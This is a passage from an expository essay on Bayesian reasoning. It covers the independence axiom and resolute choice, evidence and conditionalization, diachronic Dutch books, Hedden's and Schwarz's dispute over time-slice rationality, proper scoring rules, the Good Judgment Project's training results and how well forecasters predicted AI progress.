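In 2026 a long discussion on LessWrong turned to independence, the axiom that the Allais preferences violate. The strongest argument for the axiom comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that it follows from two principles about choices over time. The first, dynamic consistency, is that you should carry out the plan you earlier judged best. The second is that each choice should depend only on what can still happen. Philosophers call this consequentialism, though it has little to do with the moral theory of that name.

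Yudkowsky's switch illustrates the two principles. After the coin lands tails, the player ignores the heads branch, prefers the certain million and abandons the plan. But the player could instead keep the plan and drop the second principle, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute player pays one penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there, getting the gamble they wanted before the toss without paying a second penny. Violating independence therefore does not by itself produce a money pump.

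Another kind of player foresees that they would change their mind and move the switch back, so they leave it at A. This saves both pennies but gives up the gamble they preferred. They would even pay someone to lock the switch at B. A resolute player gets the same gamble without the lock, so this player would be paying for something they could have had for free. Many philosophers count that as a money pump too.

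Critics replied that resolute choice is hard to defend once the coin has landed. The resolute player then turns down a certain million for a gamble they now like less, just to follow a plan whose other branch can no longer happen. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued this at length. Others pointed out that players who obey independence also stick to their plans, so the value of sticking to plans is no reason to give up the axiom.

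Several participants denied that the Allais preferences break the axiom. Ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million brings a regret that ordinary bad luck doesn't, so the two ways of getting nothing may be different outcomes. Yudkowsky admits that such feelings can count, but doubts that a minute's comfort should decide a choice over millions of dollars. He would have the player ask whether the extra $4 million would improve their life by at least a ninth as much as the first million, and choose B both times if it would and A both times if not. Relabelling outcomes also creates a problem for defenders of independence, because if any feature of a situation can go into the description of the outcome, no pattern of choice could violate the axiom, and it would be useless as a guide. One participant suggested a cleaner test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never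 learns the result. Someone who still has the Allais preferences in that test cannot explain them by regret.

Resolute choice and Thornley's policy both avoid their money pumps by letting possibilities that are no longer open affect the present choice. Thornley's agent remembers an option it gave up, and the resolute player sticks to a plan that took account of a branch now closed. A person who thinks that only open possibilities should matter can reject both, and then has a good argument for independence, though still none for completeness.

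## Evidence and how it should change a belief

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which raised the mammogram patient's probability of cancer from 1% to 7.8%, gives the direction and strength of the evidence. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Nearly every burglar owns gloves, but nearly everyone else does too, so finding gloves in a suspect's house hardly changes the probability of guilt.

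Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add to the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer gives odds of 1:8 that a used car has been in a crash, which is −3 bits. Mismatched paint is four times as common on crashed cars as on others, which adds 2 bits. A door that doesn't sit flush is eight times as common, which adds 3. A clean insurance record is half as common, which subtracts 1. The total is +1 bit, which is odds of 2:1, or a credence of about 67%.

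The sum is correct only if the signs are independent both among crashed cars and among sound ones. A replaced door might explain both the paint and the poor fit, even on a car whose old door had only rusted. The poor fit then adds little once the buyer has seen the paint, and counting 5 bits for the pair counts much of the same evidence twice.

On the scale of log odds, a credence of 50% is at zero, 0 is at minus infinity, and 1 is at plus infinity. No evidence of finite strength can move a credence away from 0 or 1. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. Tim thinks the stranger picked at random, so his credence in the two-headed coin rises from 1/3 to 80%. Susan began with a credence of 0, and she would stay there after a thousand heads. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep 0 and 1 for matters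 of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Conditionalization breaks Cromwell's rule because it gives the evidence a credence of 1. Richard Jeffrey generalized conditionalization to cover evidence that remains uncertain.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before looking at the evidence, a person can work out what credence each possible result would lead to. The average of these credences, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the present credence. The proof is short. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so

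P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and, by the definition of conditional probability,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

Yudkowsky named this principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The result is older, and LessWrong also lists it under its earlier names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a pump caused a breakdown. She expects, with 95% probability, that a test will show low pressure, and this would raise her credence to 93%. If x is her credence after a test that shows normal pressure, then

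0.90 = 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × x

so x is 0.33. A probable gain of 3 percentage points balances an improbable loss of 57. The likelihood ratios are just as lopsided. Low pressure is only about 1.5 times as probable if the pump is to blame as if it isn't, but normal pressure is about 18 times as probable if it isn't. An engineer who would go up to 93% after low pressure and stay at 90% after normal pressure has made a mistake somewhere. If she really expects her credence to be higher on average after the test, she should raise it now.

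People who count every result as confirmation make the same mistake on a larger scale. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because it reasoned that witches pretend to be virtuous. It treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Running away also counted against the accused, and so did staying, because the court said the devil had held her back.

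Someone who followed a single case would have heard only half of each argument, but Spee saw enough cases to hear both halves. Suppose that 60% of witches and 40% of innocent women would show fear in prison. Fear would then favour guilt by 3:2, and calm would favour innocence by the same ratio. If witches and innocent women were equally likely to show fear, neither fear nor calm would be evidence of guilt or innocence. According to Yudkowsky, this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. He concludes that people can look for evidence to test a theory, but not to confirm it.

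The principle is easy to apply too broadly. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, describes six ways of doing so. One is to think that people can't predict which way they will change their minds. The engineer can predict this with 95% confidence, because the principle fixes only the average of her later credences.

Another mistake is to dismiss any test that cannot give a negative answer. The possibility that balances a "yes" may be getting no answer, instead of a "no". Demski sometimes looks around, considers whether he is dreaming, and concludes that he is awake. He almost never manages to do this in a dream, so he hardly ever concludes from the check that he is asleep. The check is still good evidence that he is awake, because he is much more likely to complete it when he is.

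A more philosophical mistake is to discount one's own reasoning, however good it is, because most people who trust their own reasoning are overconfident. Demski replies that people should consider the details of their reasoning as well as the broad category it belongs to. Similarly, if someone who is awake doubts that they are awake, this does nothing to help people who are dreaming.

Two of the mistakes arise in conversation. Speakers who feel any pressure to say a particular thing may decide that nothing they say can count as evidence, although listeners can reasonably give them some credit for honesty. Demski has little confidence in his advice on this mistake. Listeners may assume that a claim is wrong because the speaker can't give a reason for it, but people often have good grounds that they can't put into words. The remaining mistake concerns evidence chosen to persuade.

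### Evidence that someone else has selected

The Monty Hall problem shows why the method of selection matters. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The player picks door 1. The host knows where the car is, and he always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both have goats. He opens door 3 and offers the player a switch to door 2.

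If the car is behind door 1, the host had a 1/2 chance of opening door 3. If it is behind door 2, he was certain to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he could not have opened it. The three doors started out equally likely, so their posterior odds are 1/2 : 1 : 0. The car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3, so the player should switch.

The player's evidence is that this host, following his particular rule, opened door 3. Many people update only on the fact that door 3 hides a goat, so they think the two closed doors are equally likely. They would be right if the host had opened door 2 or 3 at random and happened to find a goat, since the odds would then be 1/2 : 1/2 : 0. They would also be right if he always opened door 3 unless the car was there. The player sees a goat behind door 3 in every version, but the odds depend on the host's rule. The same problem arises with the mother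 who volunteers that she has a boy.

An advocate is like a host who wants the player to reach a particular answer. Demski used to think that listeners should ignore an advocate's arguments and consider only why the advocate took that side. By that standard, people would have to ignore a valid mathematical proof if its author had never looked for a disproof. He now recommends estimating how convincing a case the advocate could be expected to make when free to choose the arguments, then updating on how much stronger or weaker the actual case is.

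Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. It is tossed ten times, and someone arguing that it is biased sees all the results and may reveal any three. He reveals three heads. Three heads in three ordinary tosses would favour the bias by about 4:1. But even a fair coin lands heads at least three times in ten tosses about 95% of the time, so he could nearly always find three heads to reveal, and his report favours the bias by only about 1.06:1. Two heads and a tail in three ordinary tosses would slightly favour the bias. But if that is the best he can offer, the coin must have landed heads exactly twice in ten tosses, which favours the fair coin by about 600:1.

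### Why Bayes' theorem is not enough

All these calculations relate credences a person holds at one time. Before her test, the engineer's credence that the pump is to blame, given low pressure, is 93%. It is a further claim that her credence that the pump is to blame should become 93% when she sees low pressure.

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, point out that the probability axioms do little to constrain how credences change with new evidence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.30 in S, 0.30 in T and 0.15 in both together, and then learns T. The axioms require the new credences to be consistent with one another, but a new credence of 0.75 in S would not violate them. Only the rule of conditionalization requires it to be 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. Conservation of expected evidence has the same limit, because it concerns the average of a person's conditional credences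 and so forecasts the average of their later credences only if they will conditionalize.

### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis extended the Dutch book argument to changes of belief. Suppose a sailor has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and a credence of 0.7 that it will be windy given rain. But if she sees rain, her credence in wind will become 0.6 instead of 0.7. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives a recipe for exploiting her. A bettor who knows how she updates sells her three tickets today, each at a price she considers fair:

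- for 42 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is both rain and wind
- for 28 cents, a ticket that pays 70 cents if it stays dry
- for 6 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains

She has paid 76 cents. If it stays dry, she collects 70 cents and is down 6. If it rains, she collects 10 cents and sells the bettor a $1 ticket on wind for 60 cents, which is now her fair price. If the wind then comes, the dollar she wins on her first ticket covers the dollar she owes on this one, so she is down 6 cents either way. If her credence were going to rise above 0.7 instead, the bettor would reverse the trades. Skyrms also shows that a sailor with coherent credences who conditionalizes is safe from a guaranteed loss, because a bettor could use bets today to get any result he could get from her with later bets.

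The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that the sailor would foresee the loss and refuse to buy the tickets. Skyrms replied that refusing would not help, because if it rains she will still sell a ticket on wind for 60 cents, and that ticket will be worth 70 cents by her present credences. She gives rain a probability of 0.6, so her expected loss is 6 cents, which by her own reckoning is as bad as losing 6 cents for certain. This is a good reply, but it replaces a sure loss with an expected one, so it relies on expected utility as well as on the sailor's wish to avoid certain losses. Skyrms accepts that the theorem covers only agents who have a fixed rule for a known, finite list of possible observations. The theorem does not show that anyone must have such a rule.

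### Expected accuracy and dynamic consistency

Other arguments don't involve a bettor. In 1976 Peter Brown argued that people who will have to make a decision after learning something should expect to decide best if they conditionalize. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof. After each possible observation, a person who conditionalizes chooses the act with the highest expected utility by their present credences given that observation. A plan's expected utility is the average of its acts' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each observation, so no other plan can have a higher expected utility by those present credences.

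Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove a similar result in which the aim is accuracy instead of practical success. Suppose the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the wind comes and 0 if it doesn't. If the sailor now has a credence of 0.7 in wind given rain, then adopting 0.7 after it rains has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Adopting 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.22, and every other credence also does worse than 0.7. The result holds for other measures of accuracy, provided that every coherent set of credences has a better expected score than any rival when the expectation is calculated from that set.

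A lower expected score is a milder fault than a sure loss, because a plan with a lower expected score can still turn out well. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists a stronger version of the argument, based on dominance. If a person's credences and plans for updating violate conditionalization, some other combination of priors and posteriors is guaranteed to be more accurate.

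These arguments assess the sailor's updating rule before she sees the rain. If she sees it and her credence in wind becomes 0.6, she will then expect 0.6 to be the most accurate credence. A defender of the rule must therefore explain why her earlier opinion should count. Economists usually appeal to dynamic consistency, the principle that people should keep to their earlier plans. Hammond used this principle to defend the independence axiom. Today the sailor values a ticket that pays $1 if there is wind at 70 cents given rain, so she would plan to buy it for 65 cents if it rains. If her credence became 0.6 when the rain came, she would abandon the plan. She will keep every such plan, whatever the price, only if her credence becomes 0.7.

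Hanany and Klibanoff (*Updating preferences with multiple priors*, 2007) call dynamic consistency, which means sticking to earlier plans after learning something new, the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They show that dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating go together for people who maximize expected utility. People who don't may be dynamically consistent without having a single updated credence. Suppose an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions, and people bet on the color of a ball drawn from it. Many prefer betting on black to betting on red, but also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", because they like bets with known chances. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, each pair of bets becomes a choice between black and red. To keep both plans, they must choose black in the first case and red in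 the second. Hanany and Klibanoff devised updating rules that allow this by letting the updated preferences depend on which choice the person originally faced.

Dynamic consistency and conditionalization can also conflict when somebody else predicts the agent's choice. The agent may then have to choose between following its earlier plan and acting on its updated credences, and some decision theorists favor following the plan.

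### The time-slice view

Some philosophers deny that a person's earlier credences have any authority. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), argues that what people should believe depends only on their present state of mind, and that they should treat the opinions they held last year as they would another person's.

One of Hedden's cases, taken from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, concerns a traveller to Shangri La. A fair coin decides whether he goes by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by the sea, the guardians replace his memories on arrival with false memories of the mountains. He goes by the mountains and is sure of his route while he is looking at them. He learns nothing on arrival that bears on his route, so if he conditionalizes he stays sure. Hedden thinks the traveller's credence should fall to 0.5, because he would have the same memories if he had come by the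 sea. Ordinary forgetting raises the same difficulty. A man who is certain that he had cereal this morning will have forgotten it in ten years, and Hedden finds it absurd that he should still be certain then.

Hedden also considers a machine that destroys a person and creates two exact copies in different cities. He argues that what a copy should believe depends on what evidence she has, not on whether she is the same person as the original.

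He objects that the Dutch book over time assumes its own conclusion. Two prisoners who betray each other may both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet, yet it is natural to think that neither was irrational. Similarly, the sailor's trades before and after the rain are each good by the sailor's credences at the time, and the loss comes from combining them. This shows a fault only if a person's earlier and later selves have to act as a unit. DiGiovanni draws a similar conclusion about choice in *Against dynamic consistency*. Someone can bind their later self in advance, but merely intending to do something does not oblige the later self to do it.

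In place of conditionalization, Hedden proposes that there is a uniquely rational prior, and that people should always have the credences it gives when conditioned on all their present evidence. As long as they only gain evidence, the results are the same as with ordinary updating. The drawback is that he must claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of opinions. Without that claim, it is hard to explain on his view what is wrong with a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day for no reason, since each of his opinions might be acceptable on its own. Hedden suggests that such a person could still be at fault for being disposed to switch, but he admits that this answer might allow some wild swings of opinion.

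### Schwarz's answer

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, replies that following present evidence alone has worse consequences. Suppose a woman builds a machine that makes an exact copy of her, sitting in an exact copy of her kitchen. The copy has all her apparent memories. If she goes only by her present evidence, and that evidence favours neither kitchen, she should become 50% unsure whether she is the copy. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident that she is the original, and he gives four reasons:

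- She knew in advance everything that she would learn, and none of it seemed relevant to who she was.
- She could foresee that the change would make her beliefs less accurate.
- A bettor could sell her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if she once went to school, then buy it back for 60 cents after the copying.
- She could deceive herself. If she feared that a lump in her neck was cancer, she could have a hundred copies made, each with a harmless lump, and become confident that her own was harmless.

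Hedden could give the same answer to the bet as he gave to the sailor's. The self-deception is harder to explain away, because the copies have no bearing on whether the original woman is ill. Schwarz admits he has little hope of persuading committed opponents, and that most of his cases are far-fetched.

Schwarz's main reply is that Hedden misunderstands conditionalization. The rule governs how one state of belief turns into the next. It does not require people to look up their old credences and revise them, so it can apply even if they no longer have access to the earlier state. Abelard Podgorski had already defended rules of this kind against Hedden in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016). In Schwarz's example, if you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one is left, which depends on keeping the earlier information. In *Dynamic rationality*,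 a shorter account, Schwarz adds that people who relied only on their present sensory input would have to give up most of their beliefs about a room whenever they closed their eyes.

Schwarz argues that an ideal agent would never forget, just as it would never need time to solve a mathematical problem, but that people have limited memories and can reasonably forget the cereal. If someone knows that memory tampering will leave them with the same beliefs whatever they learn, he recommends that they update as if they had learned nothing. By that reasoning, the traveller to Shangri La should arrive with a credence of 0.5, which is also Hedden's answer.

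Hedden has since accepted that there may be rules for processes such as reasoning, if they derive from rules about what to believe at each moment. He and Schwarz can therefore agree about the traveller and most ordinary cases of learning. They still seem to disagree about the woman in the kitchen, who has lost no memories and could keep her earlier beliefs.

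## Prediction as the test of a belief

Because evidence works through the likelihood ratio, a belief that makes no observation more or less probable can never gain or lose support. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), Yudkowsky turns this into a general test, arguing that people should ask what each belief leads them to expect and give up any belief that leads them to expect nothing.

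Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the air vibrates. Another says no, because no brain registers it. Both would expect to hear the same crash on a recorder left beside the tree and to see the same result from a scan of any brain, so they disagree only about what the word "sound" means.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an English professor teaches that an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, is a "retropositional author" because his books show "alienated resublimation". The professor can explain alienated resublimation only as something that retropositional authors show. Students can repeat this in a quiz, but it gives them no idea what to expect from his books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to each other.

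The test allows beliefs about things nobody can see. Someone who drops a bowling ball from a roof needs the height of the building, about 120 metres, and the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second, to predict that the crash will come in about five seconds. Jaynes's example of a definite statement, "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", supports far fewer predictions. Someone who believes it should be surprised by a letter describing a meeting, but such a letter may never turn up. The statement is still true or false, so Yudkowsky's test works better as advice about which beliefs deserve attention than as a rule about which ones are meaningful.

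A belief can be worth holding for the comfort or friendship it brings rather than for its predictions, as some readers suggested, but those benefits are not evidence that it is true.

### Precise and vague explanations

Yudkowsky's example of a bad explanation is phlogiston, the substance that people once thought caused fire. As he tells it, believers fitted phlogiston to each fire after seeing it, so it never helped them predict what they would see. He develops the point in *A technical explanation of technical explanation*, a sequel to his introduction to Bayes' theorem. According to *Technical Explanation*, a wiki entry by bjr and PeerInfinity, a technical explanation specifies how strongly to expect each result, while a verbal one only gives a feeling of understanding.

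Suppose an experiment will produce a whole number from 1 to 100. A vague theory gives every number a probability of 1%. A precise theory gives 9% to each number from 41 to 50 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other ninety, which is about 0.11% each. The likelihood ratio favours the precise theory by 9:1 if the result is 47, and the vague theory by 9:1 if it is 83. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a theory can gain more from some results only by risking a larger loss on others. A result that a precise rival predicted correctly counts against the vague theory, even though the vague theory is compatible with every result and so can look safe.

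### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, a probability of 100% scores 0 bits, 50% scores −1, and 25% scores −2.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalizes a forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the truth, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two outcomes and is right, which scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. Being wrong would have scored 1.125. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more harshly. If a forecaster gives 0% to one of two outcomes and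 it happens, the Brier score is 2, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real credence. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p in rain, between 0 and 1, and states q. With natural logarithms, which differ from base 2 only by a constant factor, the expected logarithmic score is

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

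Its slope as q changes is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)]

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score rises until q reaches p and then falls. Stating one's actual credence is therefore the only way to maximize the expected score. For a credence of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.88 bits, while stating 0.9 gives −1.10 bits.

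A simpler rule would just award the probability given to what happened, so that 70% on the right answer earns 0.7. The expected score is then

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q

The expected linear score is a straight line in q, the stated probability. If the forecaster's credence p is above one half, the line slopes upwards and the best statement is always 100%. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 from stating 70% and 0.70 from stating 100%, so the linear score rewards exaggeration. The Brier score is proper, because its expected value for a yes-or-no question is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

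These results assume that forecasters want the best average score. Someone who mainly wants to win a contest has a reason to exaggerate, because bold forecasts make both first and last place more likely. The results also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which can be false when the event is somebody's choice.

### Calibration and informativeness

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the questions in a set turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions those will be.

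For yes-or-no questions, the average squared error of the forecasts, which is half the Brier score, splits into three parts:

squared error = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error and resolution both use forecasts grouped by the probability stated. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between how often the events in the group happened and how often events happened overall, averaged the same way. It measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Variability depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half of them turn out "yes". The table compares three invented forecasters on such questions.

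| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared error | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 bit |
| 80% or 20%, with the favoured answer right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.72 bits |
| 100% or 0%, with the favoured answer right 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

The third forecaster knows as much as the second but is overconfident. Under squared error, this still scores better than saying 50% every time, but under the logarithmic score, a single wrong forecast made with certainty receives an infinite penalty.

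### From scores to credences

The logarithmic score has a direct connection to Bayes' theorem. The probability that a hypothesis gives to a whole series of observations is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one in the light of those before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a hypothesis's total logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to all the data. For two rival hypotheses, the odds form of the theorem then becomes

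log posterior odds = log prior odds + (total score of the first − total score of the second)

Suppose one hypothesis gives rain an 80% chance every day and another gives it 50%. It rains on four of the next five days. The first hypothesis scores −3.61 bits and the second −5, a difference of 1.39 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 2.6:1. If the two started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 72%. Updating therefore amounts to keeping a running score of how well each hypothesis predicts.

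A person who holds several hypotheses can forecast by averaging their predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's current probability. If a hypothesis has a prior of w, the averaged forecasts give the whole series of outcomes at least w times the probability that hypothesis gave it. The person's total logarithmic score therefore never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind that hypothesis's score. With eight hypotheses that start out equally likely, the person is never more than 3 bits behind the best one, however long the series. The same bound makes it possible to predict with an enormous list of hypotheses, such as all computer programs weighted by simplicity.

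### Forecasting as a habit

People who adopt this standard write down forecasts with a probability and a deadline, and word the question so that nobody can argue about the answer later. For example, they would ask whether Silvio Berlusconi will leave office before 1 January 2012, not whether Italy will face political trouble. Many also practise on quizzes, where they state how sure they are of each answer and then compare their confidence with their results. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends competitions as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities on which topics. A contest run by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that shares many readers with LessWrong, had 2,975 entrants, some of them AI programs (*Open Thread 419*).

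Bets serve a similar purpose, though accepting an even bet shows only that a person's credence is above one half. In a prediction market, people trade $1 tickets like those in the Dutch book argument. Anyone whose credence is above the price expects to gain by buying, which pushes the price up, so the price acts as a group forecast. Hanson designed a market that pays traders by the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price from 40 to 60 cents earns log(0.6) − log(0.4) if the event happens and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Traders maximize their expected payment by setting the price at their own credence.

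Some bets are decided by judges because no event settles them. Rootclaim, a company that uses Bayes' theorem to calculate probabilities for public controversies, concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and its founder offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, accepted, and the two judges they had chosen decided for Miller. The decision went against one explicit Bayesian calculation, but it was based on arguments, since nobody has observed how the pandemic began.

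### A randomized test of training

The best evidence on forecasting habits comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that entered a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants forecast 199 political and economic events. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training or no training, and to work alone, alone with a view of other people's forecasts, or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and keep their probabilities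 consistent.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. In forecasts made during the first week of a question, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.44 without training and 0.40 with probability training. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The results also held under the logarithmic score. Training improved both calibration and resolution. Working in a team also improved accuracy.

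The project went on comparing trained and untrained forecasters for two more years, with an expanded course that still took under an hour. These are the average Brier scores of those who answered more than 30 questions:

| Tournament year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
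| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A gain of this size from less than an hour's teaching is impressive, and the training probably caused it, because participants were assigned at random. All of them had degrees and most had studied further, so they were not typical of the public. Leaving out people who answered few questions could also distort the comparison a little.

The experiment provides less evidence about Bayes' theorem. The course covered the basic principles of updating, but it did not require anyone to write down a prior and multiply by a likelihood ratio. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked the principles they had used in each explanation. Only the use of comparison classes, the course's name for groups of similar past events, was associated with significantly better scores. That fits the Bayesian advice to start from a sensible prior, but the forecasters chose which principles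 to use, so the link may partly reflect who used them and on which questions. The experiment also can't show that making numerical forecasts and having them scored improves judgement, because the untrained group did both. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself lead to significant improvement.

The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. In the second year they scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, against 0.46 and 0.26 for untrained people working alone. Their lead did not shrink from the first year, as it would have if they had mostly been lucky. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, while people working alone made 1.4. This looks like the frequent updating that a Bayesian would recommend, but they were chosen for their accuracy, so it is hard to say how much the updating contributed.

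Even good forecasters sometimes do badly on a single question. In one case, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate of such clashes over a period of that length, and went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone (lower is better). This doesn't suggest that 20% was a foolish forecast, because it takes many questions to tell skill from luck.

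### Calibration on LessWrong

LessWrong's own surveys offer weaker evidence. The 2014 survey included ten general-knowledge questions and asked people how sure they were of each answer. The 1,141 people who completed them expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In a ten-question quiz by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), readers were 72% sure on average and 60% correct. Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* cites a test in which 200 people were 75% confident and 45% correct.

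The three groups answered different questions, so the gaps can't be used to rank them. In the LessWrong survey, 7% of respondents correctly named the best-selling video game, while the average respondent gave themselves a 22% chance of being right. On a question about a Norse god, 87% were right and the average confidence was 75%. A quiz with more questions like the first would have made the same people look much worse. Dorst also questions whether such a gap shows that people are irrational. Someone who gives heads an 80% chance on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is reasoning well, but will look badly overconfident if the tester counts only the tosses that landed tails.

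People with closer ties to LessWrong were less overconfident in 2014. Those who had attended a workshop by the Center for Applied Rationality overestimated their score by 0.15 questions, compared with 0.39 for everyone. But they may have been better calibrated before they went.

The 2023 survey included questions about the future, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. Among the 80 people who answered every probability question used for scoring, the average squared error was 0.213, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Those who had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences averaged 0.212. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of them, and the worst had read nearly all. These results show no sign that reading about Bayesian reasoning improves forecasting, though a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed with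 so few people and questions.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A harder test is whether forecasting skill in one subject carries over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

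Other people predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario of very fast progress that they had helped write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which people who expected powerful AI soon did about as well as people who expected it later.

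Because Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo had written down numbers, they could find their own mistakes and say how large they were. Superforecasters with a strong record in geopolitics still made a large error about AI. Starting from the usual rate of change may have made their forecasts worse, because AI was improving unusually fast. These results do not test explicit Bayesian calculation, since the forecasters used many methods and some of the figures are single best guesses without probabilities.

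A reader could treat the groups as rival hypotheses and give company leaders more weight on the next AI question. The shift should be smaller than it would be for the same number of independent forecasts, because most of these depended on the same unknown, the speed of AI progress. Someone who misjudged that speed would have gotten both the revenue and mathematics forecasts wrong.

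## Where the first probabilities come from

Updating turns old credences into new ones, so it needs some credences to start from. The 1% prior for the mammogram patient came from medical records, but anyone who relies on records already has opinions about how much to trust them. If a person keeps asking what each opinion is based on, they eventually reach credences that are not based on evidence.

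Nobody has ever been perfectly rational and completely ignorant at the same time, but Schwarz explains in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* that this starting point still matters because it also determines what all later evidence supports. On some priors, everything you have ever seen and read is strong evidence that John McCain won the 2008 US presidential election.

### Three ways to learn from an urn

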